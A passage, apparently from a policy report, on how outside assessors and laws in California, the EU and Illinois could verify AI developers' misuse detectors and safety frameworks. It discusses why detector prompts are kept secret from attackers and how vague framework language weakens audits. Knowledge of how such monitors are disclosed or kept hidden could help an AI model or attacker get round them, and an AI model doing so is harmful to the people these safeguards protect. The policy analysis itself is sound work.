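A customer who distrusts one assessor could ask for signatures from two, much as Scheffler and colleagues proposed that several outside groups certify a secret list of image codes. But each additional assessor would have to read the detection logic, which raises the risk of a leak. The design also has the weaknesses of attestation and does not reveal an undeclared detector.

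### What the law requires

The assessments at OpenAI and Anthropic are voluntary, but lawmakers have begun to require some disclosure and outside review. Much of what they require concerns frameworks, which are company policies on how to identify and limit catastrophic risks from AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) summarises the rules on frameworks in California and the European Union, and Charnock and colleagues quote further duties from both jurisdictions and from Illinois.

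| Rule | What the developer must do | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework that also covers internal use of its models | The public |
| California's SB 53 | Summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Supply a framework that meets specified criteria | The EU AI Office |
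| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Have qualified independent evaluators conduct model evaluations | The evaluators examine the model |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Publish a framework that includes its approach to using third parties to assess risks and safeguards | The public |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Hire a third party each year to audit its compliance | The auditor examines compliance |

The EU's code is one way for developers of the most capable general-purpose models to show they comply with the AI Act. Its duties apply to companies that sign it.

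The duties in the table concern catastrophic risks, models and safeguards in general, not detection methods. They clearly cover a detector of attempts to build biological weapons, since it is a safeguard against a catastrophic risk, but they might not cover a detector of ordinary credential theft. Even for the biological weapons detector, a developer could describe in its framework what it monitors and how it responds to a flag without publishing the judging prompt.

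Attackers can read anything in a published framework, so a developer has a reason to describe its detectors there only in general terms. A regulator such as the EU AI Office could in principle receive more detail than the public, as an on-site assessor does. But it would then hold secrets from several companies, which would make it an attractive target for intruders.

An annual compliance audit can only be as demanding as the requirements and promises it checks. If a framework promises monitoring "as appropriate", an auditor has almost nothing to test. Stelling and colleagues found that such language was common. They scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Seven of the companies scored zero on internal audit. These 2025 scores measure the companies' written commitments,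 so actual practice may be better or worse.

A framework could be much more specific. A developer might promise that its biological-weapons detector catches at least 95% of the attacks in an independent test set and that an outside assessor reads the detector's prompt every quarter. An auditor could check the catch rate against signed test results and the quarterly readings against the assessor's signatures, without reading the prompt. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

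That penalty could also encourage vagueness, because a promise of "appropriate" monitoring is much harder to break than a promise of 95%. Charnock and colleagues identify a similar problem with voluntary assessments, which can create legal and reputational risks only for the developers that agree to them. A legal minimum for what companies must say about detectors in their frameworks, and for what auditors may read, would reduce the advantage of being less open.
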